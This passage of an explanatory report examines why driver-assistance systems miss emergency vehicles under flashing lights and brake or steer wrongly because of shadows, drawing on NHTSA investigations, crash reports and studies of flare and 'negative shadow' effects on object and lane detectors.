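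Slower shutter speeds made the scores less stable. A slow shutter gathers more light, which cameras need at night, but also more of the flash. Higher ISO settings, which amplify the signal from the image sensor, made the scores more stable, for reasons the study does not explain. Changing the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames per second made no difference.

The effect appeared with blue, yellow and red lights and on white, silver, yellow and red cars. Since colour made little difference, the gap between the two sets of lights in the pattern test probably came from another factor, such as their brightness or the way they flashed. The scores also fluctuated at all five viewing angles, though less at one.

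In the distance tests, the phone stood 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres from the car. Average scores were best at 10 metres. At shorter distances the lights saturated the picture, and at longer distances they hid the car, which filled only 0.9% of the frame at 30 metres. In the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres, Faster R-CNN did not detect the car.

All five distances tested are well short of the roughly 60 metres that a car at 65 mph needs to stop under hard braking. The effect could be stronger or weaker at 141 metres, where the driver would have to start braking to stop gently. About 22 times less light from the lamp reaches the lens there than at 30 metres, but the image of the car to be detected also covers about 22 times less area.

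Cameras built for cars may behave differently from phones and dashcams. Many automotive image sensors already reduce LED flicker, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles. That feature is mainly for pulses too fast for people to see, so it might not help with a light that flashes 1.3 times a second.

Flashing light may also spoil the picture in some cameras before it reaches the detector. To cope with scenes that are both bright and dark, many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, which works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) showed that a pulsed light can reach some exposures more than others and leave the merged picture too dark or too bright. In a test with a stationary driver-assistance camera, 23% of frames became severely dark around a traffic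 cone. However, the researchers used a light source meant to cause this fault, and on a home security camera, flashing at random frequencies did not trigger the low-visibility response that their pulses did. The study therefore does not show that emergency lights have this effect.

### Caracetamol, the proposed remedy

Feldman and colleagues tested four existing flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. Three took more than 40 milliseconds per frame on both of the graphics cards they used. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds per frame for all the processing. The fastest method took 12 to 19 milliseconds, but none of the four raised the detectors' confidence scores much.

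Flare-removal methods aim to make single photographs look better, and their developers had mostly worked with steady lights such as street lamps. *LightsOut* (2025) reports that flare removal often fails when flare covers much of the picture, as it can near an emergency vehicle at night. *DFDNet* (2025) reports significantly better detection at night after flare removal, but also notes that such methods can be too large or slow for devices with limited computing power.

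Feldman and colleagues designed Caracetamol, named after the painkiller paracetamol, to extend an existing detector. The original detector still processes each unaltered frame, so the system keeps everything it would normally find. A denoiser also removes flare from a copy of the frame and passes it to a second version of the detector, retrained for emergency lights at night. The system then combines the two sets of detections.

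The denoiser comes from a CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that learn to convert one kind of picture into another without matched examples. The team trained it on about 1,000 frames with emergency lights and 1,000 without. One network learned to add flare and the other to remove it.

There were too few real photographs of emergency lights at night to retrain the detector, so the team added artificial lights to about 27,500 night-time driving pictures. It made one set with the CycleGAN and another with a short script that painted a red or blue glow at a random place. The cruder, scripted set gave better results with the denoiser. The table shows the average confidence of detectors retrained on the scripted set when tested on the YouTube videos.

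| Detector | Original | Best existing flare removal | Retrained only | Denoiser and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | Not tested | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Almost all the gain for Faster R-CNN came from retraining. YOLOv3 needed both parts of the remedy, which together raised its lowest score from 0.18 to 0.59. The share of its detections scoring above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore have lost the vehicle more often with the remedy than without. The study did not count false detections, so it is unclear whether the retrained detectors also gave higher scores to things that are not vehicles.

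The denoiser and a retrained detector together processed 27 to 50 frames per second, depending on the detector and the graphics card. These speeds do not account for the original detector, which the full design also runs. If the two detectors ran one after the other, the YOLOv3 version would process only about 21 frames per second on the slower card. Running them at the same time would avoid the delay but need more computing power. Feldman and colleagues could not test the design on the processors that carmakers use because they had no access to them.

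### Whether the effect explains real crashes

The sixteen crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation prompted the research. According to *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article reproduced by Ben-Gurion University, researcher Ben Nassi argued that the type of vehicle could not be the cause because police cars, ambulances and fire engines differ in shape and size. That leaves the lights as a common factor, but the vehicles were also all stationary, which is a problem for driver-assistance systems even without flashing lights.

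The effect could have caused one of these crashes only if the lights were flashing, and probably only in the dark. The Wall Street Journal obtained eight of the crash reports, and lights were flashing in at least six of those crashes, according to Baker City Herald's *Exclusive video raises new concerns about Tesla's self-driving system* (2023). But the Culver City crash happened in the morning, when the effect should be weak, and similar crashes into vehicles without emergency lights show that this kind of crash can happen without flashing lights.

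Flashing lights could explain the Tesla crashes only if Tesla's detector reacted like the open-source detectors, which nobody outside the company has shown. Carmakers train detectors on their own recordings, which may include many emergency scenes. The Tesla camera in the experiment came from a 2023 car, newer than any of those that crashed.

Flashing lights could have delayed braking only if they interrupted detection for long enough. At 1.3 flashes per second, one cycle takes 0.77 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels 22 metres. NHTSA found that the scenes with video were visible for eight seconds on average, or about ten cycles. Even if the detector lost the vehicle for half of each cycle, it would still detect it in about 14 consecutive frames from a camera recording 36 frames a second. The gaps could delay braking, especially if the software waits for several consecutive detections,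 but they would not easily hide a vehicle for the whole approach. A real scene could be worse than the experiment, because several vehicles flashing out of step might leave few clear moments.

In older Teslas that had radar, it must have failed to make up for the camera. This is quite plausible, given how radar software treats stationary objects. In a car like the one in Culver City, whose emergency braking needed radar and camera to agree, even a brief failure by the camera to detect the emergency vehicle could delay braking.

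The best-documented case is a crash in Montgomery County, Texas, on February 27, 2021. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot, travelling at 54 mph (87 km/h), hit police vehicles that were blocking its lane and injured five officers. The Journal obtained the dashcam video and part of the car's data, and a transcript of its report is on VoiceTube. Earlier in the drive, the Tesla had recognised a vehicle about 120 yards (110 metres) ahead. It recognised something at the police stop only 37 yards (34 metres) and 2.5 seconds before impact. The detection was late by either figure, though the two do not fit together well, because a car at 54 mph covers 37 yards in about 1.4 seconds.

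Experts who watched the footage for the Journal said that the flashing lights had created a hazy image, which the software probably did not recognise as a stopped vehicle. The haze fits the lens-flare explanation, but the report includes no confidence scores to show whether detection varied with the flashes. The comparison with the earlier vehicle is also weak evidence about the lights, because that vehicle was probably moving, so radar could have helped to detect it.

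Feldman, Shams and colleagues do not claim that their findings explain the Tesla crashes, and on the website for an earlier version of the study they wrote, "We do not know." Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved, told WIRED that the research appeared "sound". His assessment supports the laboratory result, but only tests with a carmaker's own software could show whether it applies to the crashes.

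NHTSA had considered the possibility before the study. In April, four months before it opened the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla which conditions might limit its system and gave flashing emergency lights as an example. But when NHTSA closed the case in 2024, it described the problem as a lack of driver engagement.

When the researchers disclosed their findings, NHTSA replied that it knew of some systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". The agency did not name the systems or say that the lights had caused the failures. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. Tesla's reply applies to someone placing lights by a road to cause a crash, but not to a car that happens to meet a real emergency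 vehicle.

### Tesla's emergency-light update

By then, Tesla had changed how some of its cars respond to emergency lights, in an update released in September 2021, a month after NHTSA opened its investigation. Electrek's *Tesla says Autopilot can now detect and slow down* quotes the updated owner's manual for the Model 3 and Model Y. If the car detects emergency lights at night on a high-speed road while automatic steering is on, it slows down, sounds a chime and reminds the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. It returns to its cruising speed when the lights "pass by or cease to appear", or when the driver taps the accelerator.

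The update treats the lights as a reason to slow down even if the car has not detected the vehicle beneath them. That could help when flare hides the vehicle, but only if the car detects the lights early enough. The detector built by Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues found blue lights up to 70 metres away in field tests. A car travelling at 65 mph can just stop within that distance by braking hard, but needs about twice as far to stop gently. Tesla's detector may have a longer range.

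In a letter on October 12, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla which crashes had motivated the update and whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of the crashes under investigation. Tesla's recordings could provide far better evidence on the second question than an experiment with open detectors. The agency also asked whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, why. US law requires manufacturers to file one within five working days of learning of a safety defect, even if an over-the-air software update fixes it.

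At least one of the sixteen crashes happened after the update, in Desert Center, California, in January 2022, according to NHTSA's list. The agency does not say whether that car had the new software or whether lights were flashing. On the *Autosteer* page of its Model S manual, Tesla warns that the car "may not detect lights from emergency vehicles". It also lists bright light shining into the cameras among the conditions in which automatic steering is unlikely to work as intended.

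## Phantom braking and shadows on the road

Phantom braking occurs when a car slows without the driver's input and with no obstacle to justify it. At emergency scenes, cars made the opposite error, braking too late or not at all for a real vehicle. Owners of many makes have complained of phantom braking, and some blame shadows across the road. Shadows can also cause a steering error when lane-detection software mistakes a strip of sunlight for a painted line.

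### Three events that drivers confuse

Adaptive cruise control sometimes slows a car for no visible reason. This can happen only while the driver has cruise control on, alone or as part of a Level 2 system. Pressing the accelerator overrides the braking. NHTSA's phantom-braking investigation of Tesla covered only this kind of event.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can also activate falsely, even when the driver is not using cruise control. In the Teslas that NHTSA investigated, AEB also gives audible and visual collision warnings, so if the car slowed without a warning, cruise control was probably the cause. Most of NHTSA's investigations of other carmakers concern false AEB activation.

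A car may also stop completely in a live lane. A false alarm could cause this if the braking lasted long enough, but some cars are designed to stop when the driver no longer responds to warnings. Someone watching from another car could not tell which had happened.

### The complaints about Tesla

NHTSA opened its investigation on February 16, 2022. Complaints had begun to climb the previous November, reaching 99 by the end of the year and 314 by the opening date, according to the closing document. The opening document gives 354, and NHTSA does not explain the difference. Owners said their cars braked without warning, often several times in one drive (Autoblog, 2022). AP's *Tesla Faces Another US Investigation* noted that nobody had yet reported a crash or an injury.

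The case first covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, but the final figure for the same model years was 695,000. In July 2024, NHTSA used *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) to ask Tesla to update its data. By the time the case closed, the agency had 1,182 complaints made to NHTSA and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Removing duplicates left 25,900 incidents, so about 1,000 of the complaints to NHTSA must already have been in Tesla's records.

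The closing document also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, without specifying which reports that count covers. If it covers all of them, the reports came from about 0.5% of the cars, with an average of seven reports for each of those cars. That would fit the owners' accounts of repeated braking. It would also mean that something about particular cars, roads or drivers made the problem much more frequent for some owners than others.

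The typical loss of 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds covers a wide range of braking severity. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a gentle deceleration of 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. The middle of both ranges, 15 mph in two seconds, gives 3.4 m/s², slightly above the maximum of 3 m/s² that cruise control applies in ordinary use. NHTSA does not publish the distribution of incidents across this range.

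Many owners mentioned sunshine and shadows, which suggests a link to the braking but doesn't establish one. On a sunny day, most roads with trees, signs or bridges have shadows, so a driver whose car braked at random would often find one nearby. A driver who sees no vehicle ahead will also look for another explanation, and a shadow is an obvious one. To show that shadows cause the braking, NHTSA would need to know how often the same cars crossed similar shadows without slowing, and its closing document doesn't include that figure.

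### Why a shadow can look like an obstacle

There is at least a good physical reason to suspect shadows. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) sets out a standard model of how shade changes a picture. The brightness $I$ that a camera records at a point is roughly

$$I = A \times L \times R$$

where $L$ is the light that would reach the surface in full sun, $R$ is the share of light the surface reflects, and $A$ is the fraction of the light that remains in shadow. In full sun $A$ equals 1.

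The camera records only the product of the light falling on a surface and the fraction the surface reflects. Suppose asphalt reflects 10% of the light and a shadow lets through a fifth of it. The shaded asphalt then reflects 2% of full sunlight, as does a nearly black object that stands in full sun and reflects 2% of the light. Both look equally bright to the camera, so a single pixel is not enough to distinguish the shaded road from the dark object.

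The edges of a shadow don't help a camera identify it either. They are slightly blurred because the sun is a disc about half a degree wide, not a point. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the shadow of a sign gantry 6 metres above the road has a blurred edge about 11 centimetres wide on the asphalt. From 60 metres away, this strip is much thinner than one pixel, so the camera records a dark patch with a sharp outline, much like that of a solid object.

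A solid object has height, but a single picture shows height only indirectly. Suppose the camera is at height $h$ and a shadow covers the lane from distance $d_1$ to distance $d_2$. An upright board at distance $d_1$ would fill the same part of the picture if its height were

$$H = h\left(1 - \frac{d_1}{d_2}\right)$$

With the camera 1.4 metres up and a shadow stretching from 60 to 90 metres ahead, $H$ is 0.47 metres, so the shadow fills the same part of the image as a dark box of that height, which a car must not hit.

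People use other clues to tell a shadow from a solid object. Lane markings continue through a shadow, the texture of the asphalt stays the same, and a nearby tree or bridge could have cast it. A neural network trained on many pictures of shaded roads can learn these clues too, and it usually does, since cars on cruise control do not brake at every tree shadow. But the clues weaken with distance, because a shadow 60 metres away may be only a few pixels high in the image. Faded markings or an unusual shape could weaken them further.

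### What other measurements would add

A moving camera can provide evidence of height that a single picture cannot. As the car approaches, the far edge of a flat shadow moves through the picture differently from the top of an upright box. In the example above, with a camera that has 40 pixels per degree, the dark patch starts out 18 pixels high in both cases. After the car has driven 10 metres, the positions of the upper edge differ by about 3 pixels, and after 20 metres by about 8. Software can measure that difference, but driving 20 metres takes 0.7 seconds at 65 mph and leaves 40 metres to the possible obstacle. Hard braking from that speed takes about 60 metres. Because the system cannot always wait for clear evidence, designers accept some false alarms.

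Two cameras side by side would distinguish a shadow from a box sooner than one. If they are 30 centimetres apart, an object's position differs between their pictures by about 11 pixels at 60 metres and about 8 at 90 metres. A shadow stretching between those distances would therefore shift by different amounts at its near and far edges, while the bottom and top of a box would shift by the same amount. The comparison needs only one pair of pictures, though heat haze, vibration or slight misalignment of the cameras could obscure a difference of 3 or 4 pixels.

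Radar can also help, because a shadow reflects no radio waves. The lack of an echo is useful evidence that a dark patch is not a car-sized obstacle, but weaker evidence that it is not a cardboard box or a tyre, which may reflect little. Radar is less helpful when a bridge or gantry casts the shadow, because the structure returns a strong stationary echo from roughly the same distance and car radar measures height poorly. The echo could then appear to confirm the camera's false detection of an obstacle. Lidar measures the distance to each point directly, so it would show that the shaded asphalt is flat.

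NHTSA has some evidence that the choice of sensors mattered. Tesla stopped relying on radar in mid-2021, and its complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition". The radar may previously have overruled false obstacles in the camera image, or the new camera-only software may have been immature. Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected slowing, and complaints later fell. Since the updates could not add radar to the cars, this favours immature software as the explanation, provided that the fall in complaints reflects a fall in phantom braking.

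The investigated cars offered a way to test this, because model year 2021 spans the change and should include similar cars built with and without radar. Comparing how often each group braked unexpectedly per mile, on the same roads and with software of the same age, would give much stronger evidence than a match in timing, but NHTSA published no such comparison.

### Bridges, trucks and speed limits

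Bridges and overhead signs are also suspected triggers of phantom braking. Some of the best evidence is that Ford made its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, partly because the sensors can mistake such structures for stopped vehicles. A carmaker would be unlikely to give up such a useful response over a trivial problem. However, Ford's explanation does not establish how often such braking would occur or whether bridges cause it in other makers' cars.

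The typical error with a bridge also differs from the error with a shadow. A bridge is a real object, and the sensors may measure its distance correctly, but the system misjudges its height or the shape of the road. Where a road dips and then climbs towards an overpass, for example, the overpass can lie straight ahead of the sensors even though the road passes well beneath it.

Oncoming trucks could cause false alarms if the software predicts the car's path wrongly. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, in a country that drives on the right, the oncoming lane crosses the line straight ahead of the car about 86 metres away. Software that underestimates the bend will place a truck at that point in the car's path. If both vehicles are travelling at 60 mph, the software would predict a head-on crash in 1.6 seconds. The predicted crash disappears as the truck follows the bend.

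The evidence for oncoming trucks as a trigger is weaker than the geometry might suggest. NHTSA's closing document does not mention them. It reports only that drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their own lane, so there may have been one in another lane. Ayoub and colleagues quote a complaint about a related error, in which a 2019 Honda CR-V travelling at about 45 mph braked abruptly because of a vehicle apparently passing on its right. The dealer cleaned road dirt off the sensor, but the problem returned within thirty minutes. One complaint cannot show whether the dirt, the other vehicle or something else caused the braking.

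A wrong speed limit can make a car slow down even when the system has not falsely detected an obstacle. Some cruise controls adjust their speed to limits stored in a map or read from signs. If the map assigns a slip road's limit to the motorway next to it, the system may slow the car from 65 to 45 mph, as designed. To the driver, this would look like phantom braking, and a drop of 20 mph is within the range that Tesla owners described. NHTSA's closing document does not mention map errors or whether the agency checked for them.

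The place and time of the braking can help to separate these causes. In a December 2025 complaint copied in CarComplaintData's *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, an owner reported being able to reproduce the braking "on the same parts of the highway". This suggests a fixed cause, such as a bridge, a sign or a map error, and makes a passing truck unlikely. A bridge's shadow could also be the cause, because it falls in nearly the same place at the same time each day. Driving the same stretch under thick cloud would help to test this, since the shadow would be gone but the bridge and the map would be unchanged.

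### Why NHTSA closed the Tesla case

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, and made the decision public on July 2, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency cited a low hazard because it had identified no collisions among the 25,900 incidents, the cars had stayed in their lanes without stopping completely, and drivers had typically ended the slowing by pressing the accelerator. It also concluded that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash.

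A simple calculation supports this for most traffic. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, the first loses $\Delta v$, and the second slows in the same way after a delay $\tau$. The gap between them then shrinks by

$$\Delta d = \Delta v \times \tau$$

If a car suddenly loses 20 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres, which shrinks to 50. A driver following half a second behind has 16 metres, which shrinks to about 2, and if that driver looks away and takes three seconds to react, the cars collide. The hazard therefore depends mainly on how closely and attentively other people drive. Thousands of incidents without an identified crash are good evidence that the hazard was low on average, though not that it was zero.

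Some crashes may also be missing from the files. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* says that phantom braking triggered an eight-car pile-up, and the outlet had published footage of it. NHTSA's closing document does not discuss that crash, and the article does not give the car's model year or any data on why it slowed.

NHTSA's other reason for closing the case was that reports had fallen, from 45 incidents reported in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closing date. If these are among the 1,182 complaints made directly to the agency, about 94% of those complaints came before 2024. Tesla's updates may well have helped, but NHTSA gives no figures for the weeks before and after them. Owners may also have stopped complaining once they had reported the problem, or stopped using cruise control on the roads where it occurred. The agency observed that complaints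 tended to coincide with a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. If publicity encouraged people to complain, less publicity could explain part of the decline.

Tesla could answer the question better than anyone counting complaints, because its cars send driving data back to the company. The useful figure would be the number of unexplained slowdowns per million miles on cruise control, before and after each update, but the closing document does not contain it.

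NHTSA neither concludes that shadows triggered the braking nor rules them out, and it does not trace any incident from the camera image to the braking command. Its decision applies only to the 2021 and 2022 model years. The owner of the 2026 Model Y reported that Tesla had declined to work on the car. One complaint about a newer car is weak evidence of a widespread problem, but it shows that the symptom is not limited to the model years NHTSA investigated.

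### False braking in other makers' cars

False alarms were common in complaints well before the Tesla investigation. In a Toyota-funded study, Ayoub and colleagues searched 440,999 complaints that NHTSA received between October 2015 and May 2021 about makes including BMW, Ford, Honda, Toyota and Volkswagen. They used keywords to find 1,141 complaints about driver assistance, which they sorted by cause and effect. False alarms, in which the car suddenly braked with nothing on the road, accounted for 17.3% of the causes, and failures to respond to a real hazard accounted for 13.1%. Another 22.6% of the complaints gave no identifiable cause.

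For emergency braking alone, the difference was much larger, with 45.3% false alarms against 13.5% failures to respond. These percentages don't show how often each failure occurs, because drivers notice whenever the car brakes for nothing but usually don't notice that it missed a hazard if they brake in time themselves. Failure to respond followed by a collision was the third most common combination of cause and effect, with 46 complaints, while no combination of a false alarm and a collision was among the ten most common.

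The 17.3% leaves out at least some complaints that would count as phantom braking, because the study classes some braking at shadows as a "recognition error", meaning that the car takes one thing for another. Its example is a complaint about a car that brakes on adaptive cruise control "when it sees shadows on the road". Among complaints about Autopilot, false alarms were not one of the five most common causes. This fits the timing that NHTSA noticed, because the data end just before Tesla switched to cameras alone, but only about 145 of the complaints concerned Autopilot.

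Honda has faced the largest investigation into false AEB. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the investigation with 278 complaints about the CR-V and the Accord, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. When NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the agency had received 1,294 complaints itself, and the totals from all sources were 47 alleged crashes and 93 alleged injury incidents. Carrier Management (2024) gives figures of around 3 million cars and 2,876 reports.

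NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second case, which involves the Honda Insight and Passport and three alleged crashes. Two 2024 documents with the same title cover NHTSA's investigations of the Volkswagen Atlas and the Fisker Ocean. The table compares the number of reports with the number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Stage and opening date |
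|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | Engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1.9 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 |
| Fisker Ocean | 6,813 | 8 | 1.2 | Preliminary evaluation, May 2024 |

The rates are similar, but they are a poor way to compare the systems. Owners of older cars have had more time to complain, and owners of some makes may complain more readily. Tesla's 25,900 incidents work out at 37 per 1,000 cars, but the count comes mostly from the company's own records and can include several reports about one car.

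Crashes allow a fairer comparison, because Honda and Tesla owners sent NHTSA similar numbers of complaints. Of the 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, 31 alleged a crash, or 2.4%. None of the 1,182 complaints about Tesla did, though about 28 would have at Honda's rate. The crashes are allegations, and owners may be more likely to complain after a crash than after a fright. Still, the gap is large, and the most likely explanation is that emergency braking slows a car more sharply than cruise control does, so drivers behind have less time to react.

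False emergency braking also affects heavy vehicles. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the trucks' emergency braking systems may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly.

Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had described it as normal. Both responses are to be expected with a functional insufficiency. If a false alarm happens only at a particular bridge or when the sun is low, a mechanic will not find it in the workshop and a test of the parts will show no fault, but the braking is still just as dangerous.

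Little is known about the triggers in these cars. Honda's owner's manual lists shadows and sudden changes between light and dark among the conditions that can limit emergency braking, according to Lemon Law Help, a law firm that seeks clients with such complaints. Even if the firm's paraphrase is accurate, the warning does not show that shadows make the system brake. Honda's system uses radar as well as a camera, so a second kind of sensor evidently does not prevent all false alarms.

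### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 are harder to classify. On October 6, at about 9:25 p.m., a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A tractor-trailer tried to avoid it but clipped its rear and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second tractor-trailer. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported that state troopers did not know why the car had stopped.

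The other crash happened just after 3 a.m. on October 31 in Mesa, Arizona. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that a Ford F-350 pickup hit the rear of another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway. The Tesla's driver also died. Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died* also pairs the two crashes, but both outlets rely on Electrek's reporting.

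Electrek matched each crash to a report that Tesla had filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. For the Florida crash, the city, model and month matched, and the times agreed to within minutes. In both reports, Tesla listed its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla withheld its account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain, so the public cannot learn from these reports why the cars stopped.

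TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that "engaged" can refer to any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The status alone therefore does not prove that the system was controlling the car when it began to slow, or that the system rather than the driver applied the brakes.

Electrek names phantom braking as the obvious suspect but acknowledges that a driver might have had a medical emergency while the system was engaged. An incident on Interstate 75 in Florida in April 2026 shows how an unresponsive driver can lead to such a stop. Hoodline's *Troopers Bust Sarasota Woman Snoozing In Tesla On I-75 For DUI* (2026) reports that troopers found a Tesla stopped in the middle lane at about 2 a.m. with its driver asleep, after the car's alerts had failed to wake her. According to the OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot,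 Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026), the car stopped because it had detected that she was unresponsive. A driver's sudden illness could have led to the same outcome.

The October crashes also fit poorly with the complaints that NHTSA investigated. The cars in those complaints slowed by 10 to 20 mph without stopping completely. Both fatal crashes happened at night, so shadows cast by the sun played no part. The crashed cars were from model year 2020, which the investigation did not cover and which Tesla built before it moved to cameras alone. None of this rules out a false alarm, because a different error could produce a full stop in the dark. But nobody can responsibly count either crash as phantom braking without evidence of what started the braking.

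Tesla's data could probably settle the question. A record of the braking commands should show whether each car braked after it detected an obstacle, after the driver failed to respond, or after the driver pressed the brake pedal. It would also show how long each car had been standing in the lane before the impact.

### Shadows as false lane markings

Shadows can also interfere with steering. Lane centring relies on detecting painted lines in the camera image, which are easiest to find because they are brighter than asphalt. A shadow can break a line into pieces or make it too dim to detect. Many programs are therefore designed to remove shadows from the image before detecting lines.

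Shadow removal introduces a weakness that researchers call intensity bias. The software relies heavily on brightness to decide which parts of the picture are in shade. If a narrow strip of sunlight falls inside a large shadow, the software treats the strip as a bright part of the road surface that it should preserve. This leaves a long, bright stripe on a dark background, which looks like a lane marking. In the lane-detector study, such a strip of sunlight is called a "negative shadow".

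The researchers first tested three published neural networks for lane detection: CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. They added artificial bright strips to road pictures and used a search program to find the strips that the networks most often mistook for lane lines. All three networks made this error, although HybridNets did so under a narrower range of conditions. Short or thin strips that were only slightly brighter than the surrounding road often failed to mislead the networks.

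These tests do not prove that shadow removal causes the error. A network that has learned to detect long bright stripes could make the same mistake without a shadow-removal step. The remedy might differ, since better shadow removal would help only if that step caused the error.

The researchers then tested whether false lines could steer a car. They ran openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system, in the CARLA driving simulator at speeds from 10 to 60 mph. In the first scenario, the car drove straight on when it should have turned left. In the second it drifted into the oncoming lane, and in the third it left the road on the right. The false lines caused the error in up to 100% of runs in the first two scenarios. The car left the road less often, and mainly at 35 and 60 mph. With the longest strips, the false lines caused errors in an average of 93% of runs across all scenarios.

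In the simulator, a single false line never made the car leave its lane. The car began to treat the wrong part of the road as its lane, but recovered by using the kerb or the real markings. It left its lane only when false lines on both sides formed a complete false lane. In ordinary driving, sunlight between trees or fence posts may easily produce one bright strip but will rarely produce a matching pair. The researchers had searched for the most effective patterns, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often natural shadows cause trouble.

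In a physical test, the team moved a Comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot, along a model road 1.65 metres long and shone strips of light onto the road. With strips of about 40 lux, the device travelled 63.5 centimetres before openpilot first mistook one for a lane boundary. At 757 lux, it travelled only 10 centimetres. Brighter strips took effect sooner, as the intensity bias would predict. Direct sunlight is more than a hundred times brighter than the strongest light in this test, but a camera adjusts its exposure, so the contrast between strip and road matters more than the absolute light level.

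The final test used a 2022 Honda Civic fitted with the same device, on private ground in real sunlight. Openpilot first identified the painted lines correctly. It then mistook one bright strip for a line, then a second, and steered between them into cardboard barriers. This is good evidence that the effect can occur outside a simulator. But the painted lane was only 1.6 metres wide, less than half the width of a normal US highway lane and narrower than the Civic. The study doesn't report how many times the test was repeated, and Honda's own lane-centring software was not steering the car. The result may not apply to full-sized roads or to systems that carmakers install.

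People did not notice the strips easily either. In a separate experiment, volunteers watched videos of simulated drives and reported anything abnormal. They missed the false markings in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. They also reported nothing in 86% of clear-day trials without false markings, so the strips barely increased the number of reports. The simulated car moved at only 5 to 6 mph in the videos with false markings, which gave viewers far longer to look than a motorway driver would have. But they could not feel the steering wheel move, which might have alerted a real driver.

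Adding random noise to the image or blurring it prevented almost none of the errors, and reducing the number of brightness levels prevented at most about 18%. Extreme image compression prevented 39% to 45%, but degraded the picture so badly that it would probably harm normal lane detection. The tests did not include radar, lidar or detailed maps, any of which could give the software another way to check where the lane runs. The researchers also did not retrain the networks on pictures of false lines.

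Comparing successive frames worked better. The researchers added a Kalman filter, which predicts each line's position from its earlier ones and gives less weight to detections that differ from the prediction. This prevented the software from accepting the false lane in 58.5% to 68% of cases, depending on the network. But the filter relies on the real lane continuing much as before, so it could make the software slow to follow the correct line at roadworks, where fresh paint may suddenly move the lane sideways.

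## The trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms

The same decision rule can cause a car to hit a stopped truck and to brake for a shadow. The sensors give uncertain evidence of something ahead, and the software brakes only if that evidence is strong enough. Lowering this threshold so that the car hits fewer trucks also makes it brake for shadows more often.

### The braking threshold

A sensible rule is to brake when the expected harm of not braking exceeds the expected harm of braking. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the sensors have measured, that a real obstacle is in the car's path. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the harm that braking would prevent if the obstacle is real, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the harm that braking would cause if it is not. The expected harm is then $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ without braking and $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ with it. The first exceeds the second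 when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The same formula works wherever one kind of error is worse than the other. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer-security alerts, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to the allocation of donor kidneys.

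If missing a hazard and braking for nothing do equal harm, the car should brake when the probability of a hazard is above 0.5. If missing a truck is 1,000 times as harmful as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of a truck is above 1 in 1,001, even for some objects that are almost certainly harmless.

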